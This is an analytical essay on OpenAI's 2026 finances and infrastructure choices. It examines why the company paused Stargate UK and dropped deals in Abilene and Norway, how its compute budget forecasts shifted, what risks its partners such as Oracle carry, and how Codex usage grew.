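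The two projects also differed greatly in price. OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle more than $300 billion over five years for up to 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, the 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene would have cost OpenAI $8 billion a year. All of Stargate UK would have cost about $1.2 billion a year, and its first 8,000 chips about $320 million. British electricity prices would have made the true figure somewhat higher, but $320 million is still less than Sora was reportedly losing in a year.

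OpenAI could therefore easily have paid for the first stage of Stargate UK. It was even burning cash more slowly than planned. It used $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, when a quarter of the annual forecast would have been $6.25 billion. (The company may have expected its spending to rise during the year, as it did. To reach $45 billion, it must burn an average of $4.6 billion a month from April to December, nearly four times the rate of the first quarter.)

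A lack of cash can be ruled out as the reason for the British pause. It is a more reasonable explanation for Abilene, although by February OpenAI must have been fairly confident of raising the money. The Decoder reported that SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft had already agreed to take part.

### Long contracts and borrowed money

A company can have plenty of cash and still be right to refuse a long contract. For example, a firm with $10 million in the bank can easily pay the first year's rent on an office that costs $3 million a year. But a ten-year lease would commit it to $30 million, and if sales fall short, it would be paying for space it doesn't need.

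OpenAI faced this problem on a much larger scale. The head of a venture capital firm that backs one of its rivals called it "the WeWork story on steroids", according to The Economist. WeWork rented offices on long leases and sublet them for short periods, and it collapsed under its debts when it could not grow as fast as it had promised. The investor stands to gain if OpenAI fails, but the comparison is fair in one respect: ChatGPT subscribers can leave after a month, while OpenAI's contract with Oracle runs for five years. Unlike WeWork, however, OpenAI could use spare chips to train models, and its revenue was growing much faster than any office-rental company's could.

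Refusing long contracts can also cost money. The cost of running OpenAI's models quadrupled in 2025, and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice because demand was higher than it expected. Partly as a result, its adjusted gross margin was 33 percent instead of the 46 percent it had aimed for. On revenue of $13.07 billion, the difference was about $1.7 billion. OpenAI turned down the site at Abilene soon after this shortage, so it must have thought that having too much capacity was a greater risk than having too little, or that its other campuses would be enough.

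Financing was one of the reported obstacles to the Abilene expansion, but OpenAI's partners, Crusoe and the heavily indebted Oracle, would have done most of the borrowing. Lenders with doubts about either company could have stopped the expansion, or made it too expensive, even if OpenAI was not short of cash.

Doubts about Oracle are hard to separate from doubts about OpenAI, though. Oracle expects to repay what it borrows for these data centers with the money OpenAI pays it, so lenders have to consider whether OpenAI will still be paying in five years. As Dina noted, OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so lenders have less information to judge it by. If they charge Oracle higher interest, Oracle has to charge OpenAI more. Worries about OpenAI's future could therefore have raised the price of the lease it was considering, a problem that Microsoft, which took the site instead,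 did not have.

Of the possible money problems, this one fits Abilene best, because it explains how financing could prolong the talks while OpenAI was raising a record sum from investors. It remains an inference, since none of the companies has published the terms they discussed.

### Restraint before a listing

Bloomberg connected the British pause with OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. On that reading, the company was putting its finances in order, as many do before a listing. It would have to publish detailed accounts and disclose its commitments and risks, and shareholders could sue if the disclosures were misleading. Even a company in excellent financial health might therefore close a product that lost money every day, and replace talk of $1.4 trillion with a figure its finance staff could defend, such as the $600 billion OpenAI gave investors in February.

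This explanation fits Stargate UK fairly well. The project would have cost little to keep, but OpenAI would have had to tell future shareholders whether it intended to rent the chips. By April it could honestly have said little more than that it was still considering it. But OpenAI did not mention a listing when it announced the pause, and it could have kept the project and described it in a sentence as exploratory.

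OpenAI's decisions in the spring could hardly have lowered its cash burn in 2026. The Abilene expansion would not have had power until 2027, so OpenAI would probably have paid little or nothing for it before then. Closing the Sora app at the end of April saved perhaps $250 million by the end of the year, at the reported rate of a million dollars a day. Some of the money OpenAI spent in the second half went to capacity it had ordered in 2025, such as the buildings at Abilene that Oracle was handing over. The later overrun shows that OpenAI did not keep its total spending under control, but it is weak evidence against the idea that the company was exercising restraint when it turned down new commitments in the spring.

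If the aim was to prepare for a quick listing, it failed. On June 8, OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document American companies file before offering shares to the public. Three weeks later it was considering a delay until 2027 because Altman wanted a $1 trillion valuation, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). In August, Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). By December, OpenAI planned to list in the first half of 2027.

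### Investors' doubts in the autumn

OpenAI went back to private investors in September, hoping to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion in October. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cited sources who called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing, which suggests that the company wanted the money but did not urgently need it. Some investors then reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, and OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). It had received about $11 billion by early November. In early December it was still seeking the rest and had given investors more time.

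According to Ehsan, some existing backers had questioned the price, the way OpenAI presented annualized revenue, and spending commitments that turned out not to be binding. Landymore (2026), summarizing the *Financial Times* in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, wrote that others complained they could not see enough of the underlying accounts. An adviser to wealthy investors said that none of their clients were interested. The head of another venture capital firm had made a similar complaint about secrecy a year earlier, telling *The Economist* that in fundraising talks "you are not even allowed to ask" how much cash OpenAI was burning.

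Anthropic's listing in November made it easier to compare the two companies' finances. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including share-based pay, while Anthropic lost $567 million. According to 杨, Anthropic also took in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent. The two companies had similar valuations, but one investor in both told the *Financial Times* that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

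Even so, these investors were arguing mostly about the price. A valuation of $1.25 trillion was 47 percent higher than OpenAI's valuation in March. MGX, SoftBank, Sequoia and several other large investors were still expected to take part.

OpenAI also had a lot of cash left. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a source who said the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. This is plausible, since a starting balance of $40 billion, plus the $122 billion from March and the $11 billion from the autumn, minus $45 billion of burn, gives $128 billion at the end of 2026 if investors have paid everything they committed. That would last more than three years at the burn rate OpenAI expects for 2027.

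OpenAI had or raised $173 billion, but in July it forecast that it would burn $278 billion over the same period. It therefore needs at least another $105 billion by 2030, and more if it wants to keep cash in reserve. It could borrow some of this, though borrowing would be expensive without a credit rating, or it could sell shares in the listing. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved quickly. At a valuation of $1 trillion, selling a tenth of the company would raise about $100 billion.

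## Were power prices decisive? The comparison with Norway

Within a week of pausing Stargate UK, OpenAI gave up a direct contract for a similar project in northern Norway, where electricity is cheap. Altman had praised the Norwegian site for its "clean, affordable energy" in July 2025, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. If British electricity prices were the main reason for the pause, OpenAI should have been keen to sign in Norway.

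### Stargate Norway

OpenAI announced Stargate Norway with Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company. The two partners planned to build a 230-megawatt campus near Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle, and install 100,000 Nvidia chips there by the end of 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Stargate Norway* that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", or customer. That statement committed OpenAI to no more than its later promise to "explore" renting chips in Britain did.

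Microsoft was quicker to sign, agreeing to a binding five-year contract worth about $6.2 billion, Modern Power Systems reported. Nscale (2025) said the contract would cover about 52,000 chips. At 2.2 kilowatts each, the figure for Nscale's Loughton site, those chips would need about 114 megawatts, or half the campus's capacity.

OpenAI apparently wanted the other half. According to Quartz, an unnamed source told CNBC that OpenAI had sought roughly half the capacity but could not agree on terms with Nscale. OpenAI would not tell CNBC how much capacity it had discussed, according to w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal*. On April 14, 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 additional Nvidia chips at Narvik, from the new Rubin generation, for delivery in 2027. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From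 OpenAI* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI's talks had ended without an agreement.

"We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway," an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC, and said the company would get computing power there through Microsoft. The statement gave no amount or date. When ITPro asked whether energy prices and regulation had mattered in Norway too, OpenAI declined to comment.

### Renting from Nscale or from Microsoft

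OpenAI could use the same chips at Narvik whether it rented them from Nscale or from Microsoft, but the choice affects who would owe money to whom.

A neocloud borrows most of the money for a data center, and lenders want a signed customer contract first. Nscale and Aker committed about $1 billion to the first 20 megawatts at Narvik, including a little over $250 million of their own equity, and made later phases depend on customer contracts. Four weeks after the expanded Microsoft deal, five lenders committed another $790 million, according to Nscale (2026). The financing also includes an option for a further $790 million, still uncommitted, to add 115 megawatts.

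In return, a customer that signs directly usually has to pay for the chips whether it uses them or not. When OpenAI rents through Azure instead, Microsoft owes Nscale the rent. Microsoft can offer unwanted chips to its other cloud customers, and it would normally charge OpenAI more than it pays Nscale, to make a profit and cover the risk that the chips go unused.

The $6.2 billion contract works out to about $24,000 per chip per year, or $2.72 an hour. The companies have not disclosed the hourly rate Microsoft would charge OpenAI. OpenAI told CNBC that going through Microsoft made better use of its money because it had already promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026) describes the arrangement as "more cost-effective".

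Whether renting through Azure is cheaper depends on how much of its $250 billion commitment OpenAI would otherwise have put to good use. Suppose Nscale would charge $1 billion a year for a group of chips and Microsoft $1.2 billion. If OpenAI signs with Nscale, it owes $1 billion a year on top of its commitment to Microsoft. If it rents through Azure, the $1.2 billion counts toward that commitment and its total obligations stay the same. Azure therefore saves OpenAI money if it would have struggled to use up the commitment. If it would have filled the commitment with useful work anyway, it pays an extra $200 million a year for flexibility.

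OpenAI's choice therefore suggests that it worried more about adding to its obligations than about running out of chips in 2027. That concern fits its refusal of the Abilene expansion better than it fits a complaint about electricity. The choice gives OpenAI only limited protection, because it still owes Microsoft the $250 billion even if its growth disappoints.

Nscale may also have preferred Microsoft as a tenant its lenders would consider safer, and CNBC's source did not say which side ended the talks. Microsoft had agreed to replace OpenAI at the Abilene site in Texas only three weeks before it did so in Norway, and British electricity had nothing to do with either change.

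### What expensive electricity adds to the bill

It is possible to estimate how much British prices would have mattered. At full size, Stargate UK would have drawn about 93 megawatts. If it ran at that level all year, each extra 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour would cost

93,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.10 ≈ $81 million a year.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) gives a capital cost of $3.5 billion for a site of similar size, with 92 megawatts of IT power. Spread over five years, a reasonable working life for the chips, that is $700 million a year before interest.

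The price gap is harder to estimate. Epoch AI puts electricity at Narvik at 4 to 5 cents per unit, presumably a kilowatt-hour, against up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. The table uses 4.5 cents for Narvik. British prices are probably well above 10 cents. The Next Web reported that British industrial power cost more than four times as much as Norway's, which would mean at least 18 cents if Norway's price is taken as 4.5 cents. The British government's average for businesses in early 2026 was 24.14 pence, or about 32 cents at $1.34 to the pound.

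| Assumed British price | Gap with Narvik | Extra cost per year | Compared with yearly capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (top of Epoch AI's European range) | 5.5 cents | $45 million | 6% |
| 18 cents (four times Narvik) | 13.5 cents | $110 million | 16% |
| 32 cents (British business average) | 27.5 cents | $224 million | 32% |

The 32-cent figure is probably too high for a large data center. It includes small firms, which tend to pay more per unit, as well as taxes and network charges that the Norwegian figure may leave out. The true gap is more likely near the middle row, though no published contract shows what Stargate UK would have paid.

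Microsoft's rent at Narvik provides a rough check on the 16 percent in the table. At the middle price gap, a chip that needs 3 kilowatts, including cooling, would cost about 40 cents an hour more to run, which is 15 percent of the $2.72 an hour that Microsoft pays.

Electricity could easily decide where OpenAI runs ordinary ChatGPT traffic, because a company that can put its chips anywhere has no reason to pay 15 percent more for no added benefit. But for the ministries and banks that needed their data to stay in Britain, the premium would buy a location they required, and how busy they kept the chips would probably matter more than the price of electricity. Chips reserved for such customers might well be idle at night. If the chips stood idle 14 percent of the time, the capital cost of each useful hour would rise by as much as electricity adds in the middle row of the table. If they stood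 idle half the time, that cost would double.

Expensive power could therefore be the deciding factor against a project that OpenAI already doubted, but it probably would not have stopped one with enough paying customers. OpenAI did not sign at Narvik, even though power there was cheap.

### Doubts about Nscale

The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* points out that Nscale was the developer in both countries. OpenAI might have lost confidence in Nscale rather than in Britain or Norway.

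There were reasons to doubt that Nscale could deliver. At the end of August 2026, it had about 25,000 of the 461,000 chips in its contracts in service, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). Its site at Glomfjord, also in Norway, was six months behind schedule because of leaks in the cooling system, local regulations and construction delays. In November, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) quoted the company's warning to investors: "We will require additional capital to fund our business."

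The Narvik campus was also late and would fall far short of its original target of 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in satellite images from July 2026 that any building was operating, and expected the first two to be ready by the end of the year. The building contractor, Hent, planned to finish three buildings totaling 100 megawatts in 2027, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026).

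Some of these figures look worse than they are. Nscale signed contracts with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion on August 25, six days before the date of the chip count, so nobody could have expected those chips to be running by then. Most of the evidence also dates from months after OpenAI's decision, although OpenAI may have learned of problems privately while negotiating.

A stronger objection is that OpenAI still said it would use Narvik. Renting through Microsoft would not make Nscale build faster, but Microsoft would have to deal with a delay first and could offer OpenAI chips elsewhere in the meantime. OpenAI's choice to rent through Microsoft is therefore consistent with liking the site but distrusting Nscale.

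Microsoft and Anthropic were willing to deal directly with Nscale. Nscale's customer contracts include penalties for delays, and Anthropic can end part of its agreement if Nscale misses a deadline. OpenAI could presumably have asked for similar terms. Microsoft has since become more selective. Besides leaving Loughton, it turned down an option, worth tens of billions of dollars, to more than double its contract at Nscale's Texas data center, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Seglsten's *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (2026). Seglsten gives no reason for the decision, so it may have had more to do with Microsoft's own needs than with Nscale.

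### Google's reported lease in London

In the same week as the Norwegian news, Bloomberg reported that Google would rent chips from Nscale in Britain. ITPro wrote that Google was taking the capacity OpenAI had left open, and The Decoder presented the deal as a replacement. This seems to be a mistake, because *Google Secures Capacity at Nscale Facility in West London* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Google's West London site is separate from those OpenAI had expected to use. The only site that OpenAI and its partners had named for Stargate UK was near Newcastle.

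If the report of the lease is right, Google was willing to rent from Nscale and pay British electricity prices when OpenAI was not. This suggests that neither Nscale nor British power was unacceptable to every large AI company. But the report relies on one unnamed source and does not give the size or price of the deal. Google was also renting chips of the existing Blackwell generation, perhaps in a building that already had power, so it may have paid British electricity prices without having to wait for a grid connection.

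### Other differences between Britain and Norway

Besides lower power prices, the Narvik campus had already secured its grid capacity, whereas most of Stargate UK would probably have had to queue for a grid connection. This was an advantage of the site more than of the country. Nscale also wants to build a data center of up to a gigawatt at Hemnes, farther south, but Norway's queue is so full that another applicant would have to drop out first, according to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026).

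Copyright may have been another difference between the UK and Norway. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Stargate Pause Puts 5,000 UK Jobs, AI Growth Plans at Risk* cites a BBC report that OpenAI may have feared the UK government would abandon its planned copyright exception for AI training. None of the coverage mentions a similar worry about Norway.

These differences cannot explain why OpenAI failed to sign at Narvik, but they could explain why it kept a plan for Norway and paused the one for Britain. In April, Microsoft still had its lease at Loughton, so OpenAI could have announced that it would rent British chips through Azure as well. It did not, which suggests that it objected to something about Britain itself or saw too little demand there. The comparison with Norway cannot show whether it objected to the price of power, the wait for power or the law, because Narvik was better on the first two and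 possibly on the third.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The terms that OpenAI and Nscale discussed for Narvik would be the most useful evidence. If Nscale demanded a higher price or stronger guarantees from OpenAI than from Microsoft, the obstacle was OpenAI's credit. If OpenAI insisted on a right to leave when buildings were late, it was worried that Nscale wouldn't deliver on time. If OpenAI objected to any five-year contract, it was trying to limit its obligations, and it hardly mattered who the developer was.

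OpenAI's next steps in Europe will also help show whether power prices were decisive. If it rents chips in Britain through Azure or another cloud, it will be paying for the same expensive electricity indirectly, which would show that it had objected to the direct contract rather than to the price of power. A direct contract with a different British developer would suggest that the problem was Nscale. If OpenAI stayed out of Britain until electricity became cheaper and then went ahead with Nscale, its own explanation would be much more plausible. If it does not run a substantial amount of work at Narvik, in Norway, once the buildings open, "moving ahead" was probably a euphemism for leaving, and weak demand for computing power in Europe could explain both decisions.

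The accounts that OpenAI must publish before it sells shares may show how quickly it has to spend the $250 billion it promised Microsoft. If it has to spend the money soon, using Narvik through Azure would be a real saving. If it has longer, choosing Azure would mean that OpenAI was willing to pay extra to avoid another long contract.

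## Did OpenAI cut its computing budget?

In February 2026, OpenAI may have cut only the computing budget figure it gave in public. That month, it told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030, which looked like a drastic cut from the $1.4 trillion Altman had been talking about a few months earlier. By July, the forecast had gone back up to at least $750 billion.

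### The planned totals

The $1.4 trillion was the most that OpenAI might pay over eight years under its deals with cloud and chip companies, according to *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025). Adding up such deals takes some judgment. The investor Tom Tunguz counted $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035, including $90 billion that AMD could earn if OpenAI takes all 6 gigawatts of its chips.

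The February figure stops at 2030, so it covers about five years. That same month, Muppidi and Palazzolo reported in The Information's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* that OpenAI's internal forecasts showed $665 billion for training and running its models. Training accounted for nearly $440 billion of that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The $65 billion difference from the figure for investors could come from rounding or from costs that one total leaves out.

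The *Wall Street Journal* reported the increase to $750 billion on July 22, according to now財經's *AI丨OpenAI算力開支目標飆升至7500億美元* (2026). In a presentation prepared the same month, OpenAI put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. Stan warns that "infrastructure" may include things the February figure did not, such as buildings or power equipment. That might also explain the $106 billion gap between the two July totals.

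| Date of figure | Planned total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion in commitments | eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026, for investors | $600 billion for compute | 2026–2030 | $120 billion |
| February 2026, internal | $665 billion for training and running models | 2026–2030 | $133 billion |
| July 2026, unnamed sources | $750 billion for compute | 2026–2030 | $150 billion |
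| July 2026, presentation | $856 billion for compute and infrastructure | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

Going by these averages, OpenAI cut its spending by almost a third in February and had restored nearly all of it by July. But OpenAI pays for most data centers only once they are running, so its payments should start low and climb. Suppose the payments under the $1.4 trillion rise by the same amount every year, from one share in 2026 to eight shares in 2033. That makes 36 shares, of which 15 fall due by the end of 2030:

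$1.4 trillion × 15 ÷ 36 ≈ $583 billion.

The $600 billion and $1.4 trillion figures could therefore describe the same plan, with cutoffs of 2030 and 2033 respectively. The first year's share would be about $39 billion, which is plausible for a company that expected in February to pay out about $55 billion in total in 2026. The drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion is not evidence of a cut, though one can't be ruled out because OpenAI has not published its payment schedule.

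If payments did follow this pattern, the figure in the July presentation was 47 percent higher than the $583 billion. The money should also buy more computing power each year as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's next Texas campus will provide about twice as much computing power per dollar as Abilene, so OpenAI's computing power would grow rapidly even on a flat budget.

### What OpenAI was planning in February

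OpenAI's internal forecasts were rising when it gave investors the lower figure. In February, it expected to bring in about 27 percent more revenue over the next five years than in its previous forecast, and to burn $111 billion more. Its planned payments equal revenue plus burn, so they must have gone up too.

The previous forecast dated from the third quarter of 2025, before OpenAI had signed some of its largest deals. The company may have raised its plans further that autumn and then trimmed them over the winter. If so, the February figure was lower than its plans at the peak of the deal-making but higher than its plans that summer.

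Smith reported that those summer plans already included almost $100 billion for backup data center capacity, in case new products or research needed more than OpenAI expected. At the Oracle contract's rate of $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year, that would pay for 1.5 gigawatts for five years. The Abilene expansion would have cost about $40 billion over the same period. The expansion looks like the sort of capacity a company would drop first, because OpenAI had other campuses under contract.

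Altman defended spending on this scale in November 2025, writing that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much. Four months later the company turned down the Texas site. This may not be a complete reversal, since OpenAI also says it commits money "in tranches against real demand signals", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. A company that works this way will announce more sites than it uses. The policy is also convenient, because OpenAI can describe almost any retreat as waiting for demand.

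### Why the forecast went up

东方财富网 reported in *6000亿美元→7500亿美元 OpenAI被曝大幅提高算力支出预测* (2026) that the forecast rose to $750 billion because OpenAI had reached new agreements with cloud companies and because Stargate was going badly, which led OpenAI to do more to build its own data centers. The second reason does not fit well with Katti's confident account of the other sites in March, though by July the New Mexico campus had run into trouble over its gas pipeline.

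Hess writes that OpenAI also hoped the extra computing power would give its models an edge over competitors', and that some observers thought the investments were too large. People inside the company seem to have worried about having too little computing power. 鲍 and 张 reported that on September 9 the *New York Times* quoted an unnamed person who said OpenAI was still very short of it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently said that supply could meet only about 70 percent of demand, so a bigger budget would not have ended the shortage quickly.

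OpenAI gave investors the $600 billion figure while asking them for more than $100 billion, so it had good reason to look careful. It prepared the $856 billion figure for a computing deal, where high demand for chips would help. Some of the increase may therefore be presentation. But the $750 billion figure comes from people who described OpenAI's budget to the *Journal*, and The Information reported that actual spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. The increase was probably real, even if the true figure is nearer $750 billion than $856 billion.

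The $750 billion began as a forecast, which can include capacity that OpenAI has not yet ordered, but later articles treat it as money OpenAI already owes. Ehsan calls it "commitments", and 杨 describes it as the expected cost of computing agreements. A large part of it is under contract. OpenAI has agreed to pay more than $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $138 billion to Amazon, or about $688 billion in all. Some of these payments fall after 2030, and those to Microsoft have no published schedule. Even so, OpenAI could not return to a much smaller budget just by announcing fewer new sites.

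### How partners' money affects cash burn

Stan points to partner financing to explain how OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn could fall slightly while its planned spending rose.

Suppose a partner builds a one-gigawatt data center in 2027 for $50 billion, the industry executives' estimate, and OpenAI starts using it in 2028. If OpenAI paid for the construction itself, it would spend an extra $50 billion in 2027. If it rents at the Oracle rate, it pays nothing in 2027, about $40 billion from 2028 to 2030, and another $27 billion in 2031 and 2032. The rent totals $67 billion, more than the construction cost, because the partner also has to cover interest, electricity and staff and wants to make a profit. A forecast that ends in 2030 leaves out the $27 billion paid in 2031 and 2032.

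Partner financing is real, but the contrast Stan describes comes partly from comparing different months. She compares July's computing plans with February's, but July's cash burn forecast with May's. Both rose between February and July, with forecast burn increasing from $179 billion to $278 billion.

Most of the money in the July plan was supposed to come from customers. OpenAI expected revenue to grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew by the same percentage each year, it would total about $760 billion over the five years. Adding the $278 billion of expected cash burn gives about $1.04 trillion, which would cover the $856 billion for computing and infrastructure and leave about $180 billion for staff and other expenses.

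The plan is therefore consistent on paper, but it depends heavily on sales. If revenue were a fifth lower than planned and OpenAI could not reduce its payments, it would burn about $430 billion instead of $278 billion. Its partners will have paid for many of the buildings and chips before anyone knows whether OpenAI has made those sales.

### Who loses if OpenAI's revenue falls short

Oracle has the most at stake. In mid-2026 it had $638 billion in signed contracts that it had not yet fulfilled, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to 鲍 and 张. OpenAI's contract makes up nearly half of that total if Oracle counts the whole contract.

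Tunguz spreads the contract evenly, at $60 billion a year from 2027 to 2031. Oracle's whole cloud infrastructure business was taking in about $23 billion a year when Oracle reported those results. For OpenAI, $60 billion would be more than half of the revenue it now expects in 2027, and nearly all of the $62 billion it forecast in February. The 2027 bill should be much smaller, since most of the capacity is still in development and OpenAI pays for it as it comes into use. Later bills would then be larger.

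Oracle has to spend its own money first. Its capital spending came to $55.7 billion, and its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. (鲍 and 张 attribute both figures to a single quarter, but the figures probably cover the full fiscal year, since Oracle expects to spend about $70 billion in the next one.) Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares, when its debts were already three to four times its equity. If OpenAI paid less than it had promised, Oracle would still owe interest to its lenders and rent to the companies that own the buildings.

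Oracle could look for other tenants. It would probably have found them easily in September, when customers were paying extra even for old chips. By early December the market looked weaker, and The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia chips. OpenAI would be most likely to cut back when demand for AI was disappointing everywhere, which is also when Oracle would have trouble finding other tenants.

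CoreWeave is in a similar position on a smaller scale. It had about $104 billion of orders at the end of June, but it burned $5.7 billion in the second quarter and depends on loans, prepayments and new shares to expand. Microsoft is much safer because its operations bring in $58 billion of cash a quarter, though Ehsan points out that it would also need other tenants if OpenAI cut back.

OpenAI has so far left most of the borrowing to these companies. It now plans to borrow from the debt markets itself, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in cash this year, The Information reports* (2026). That would give it more control over what it builds, but it would have to repay lenders whether or not it needed the capacity.

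### What OpenAI added after April

The largest new project is the campus in Effingham County, Georgia, which OpenAI calls Project Camellia. OpenAI announced it on July 22, the day the *Journal* reported the higher budget. At 3.2 gigawatts, it would be more than five times the size of the Abilene expansion and about 34 times the size of Stargate UK. The first few hundred megawatts are due in 2028, according to now財經.

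*OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data center* (Collins, 2026) gives a cost that works out to about $9.4 billion per gigawatt, in line with the cost of a building without chips or its own power plant. With chips, at the executives' rate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $160 billion. Power will arrive in phases until 2032, so any total that stops at 2030 would leave out part of that cost.

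Georgia will not help with a shortage in 2026 or 2027, when OpenAI depends on sites it arranged earlier. The four buildings at Abilene that Oracle handed over between March and September provide about 412 megawatts of IT power, more than four times what all of Stargate UK would have used.

Other additions are harder to date or to count:

- OpenAI's agreement with Amazon grew from $38 billion over seven years in November 2025 to $138 billion over eight years by September 2026. It includes 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. OpenAI may have agreed to some or all of this before April.
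- Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeno, the chip it is developing with OpenAI, in its 2027 fiscal year. This is the first stage of the 10-gigawatt deal from 2025. Broadcom has warned that land, power and finished buildings will determine the timing.
- OpenAI's contracts with Oracle reached 6 gigawatts by September, but that is hardly an increase. Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts and the 4.5 gigawatts agreed in July 2025 already came to 5.7.

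Of these, only the Georgia campus is clearly both new and large. OpenAI resumed adding sites after the spring, but much of its growth in 2026 came from carrying out earlier agreements. This fits the forecasts fairly well, because the plans for later in the decade grew most.

### The midterm elections and the promises of November

*OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, after campaigning for curbs on data center construction, and that voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026) describes the Democrats' position more cautiously, as a concern many of them had voiced. The local measures may matter sooner, because data centers need local permits to open and the new members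 of Congress do not take their seats until January.

Two days after the vote, OpenAI published a set of promises called the National Community Compact in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. The company repeated its January commitment to pay for all the electricity its data centers use and any grid improvements they require. It also promised to reduce its power use when grid demand is high, publish building plans and noise estimates before construction starts, and report on each site every year. It said it would stop asking local officials to sign general nondisclosure agreements, though it may still seek narrower ones to protect security information and trade secrets.

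OpenAI also promised "financial assurances" to protect other electricity customers if it delays or cancels a project. If a utility builds power lines for a data center that never opens, other customers can end up paying for them. If OpenAI has to put up money in advance, withdrawing from a site will cost it more than it did at Abilene.

However, the promises apply only to future American campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). They would not cover most of the capacity that OpenAI expects to use before 2030, which is in buildings owned by other companies. OpenAI did ask lawmakers to require all AI companies to pay for their own electricity and to limit nondisclosure agreements. Such rules would also apply to its partners and competitors.

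Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources* that OpenAI said it had been working on the promises before the election. This is believable because the commitment on electricity was already ten months old, and in July OpenAI had offered concessions to residents in Georgia to head off opposition there. But the election result probably influenced when OpenAI published the promises.

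OpenAI was also discussing whether to revise its expectations for capacity in 2027 because new restrictions could delay permits, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). It has not announced a revision. The campuses due in 2027 were already under construction, so restrictions on new projects would be more likely to affect capacity for 2028 and later. But officials can also delay a project after work has started, as New Mexico had already done by refusing to allow a gas pipeline.

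Friar told CNBC on November 6 that OpenAI's U.S. expansion would continue. Asked about the midterms, she said she had to think about "how do we keep investing to meet customer demand", and that OpenAI would keep building relationships with communities to "get the compute we need", according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). She did not promise a specific amount of capacity for 2027, so OpenAI could keep expanding and still receive some data centers later than planned.

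## Did the concentration on coding pay off?

When Fidji Simo told OpenAI's staff to concentrate on coding and business users in March 2026, about two million people were using Codex each week. By October, Codex and a related product together had more than 40 million weekly users, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was reportedly about $25 billion in February. It reached roughly $50 billion by the end of September but then stopped growing. The change of priorities came before most of this growth, but so did several new models and price cuts.

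### How many people use Codex

| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | about 0.6 million | Codex |
| March | more than 2 million | Codex |
| June 2 | more than 5 million | Codex |
| July 16 | more than 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| About August 21 | 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| October | more than 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

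The first figure comes from 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), which also says Codex had fewer than a million users in the first quarter. That conflicts with Simo's figure of two million in March, and was probably true only in the first weeks of the quarter. According to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, Thibault Sottiaux of the Codex team gave a figure below one million for February.

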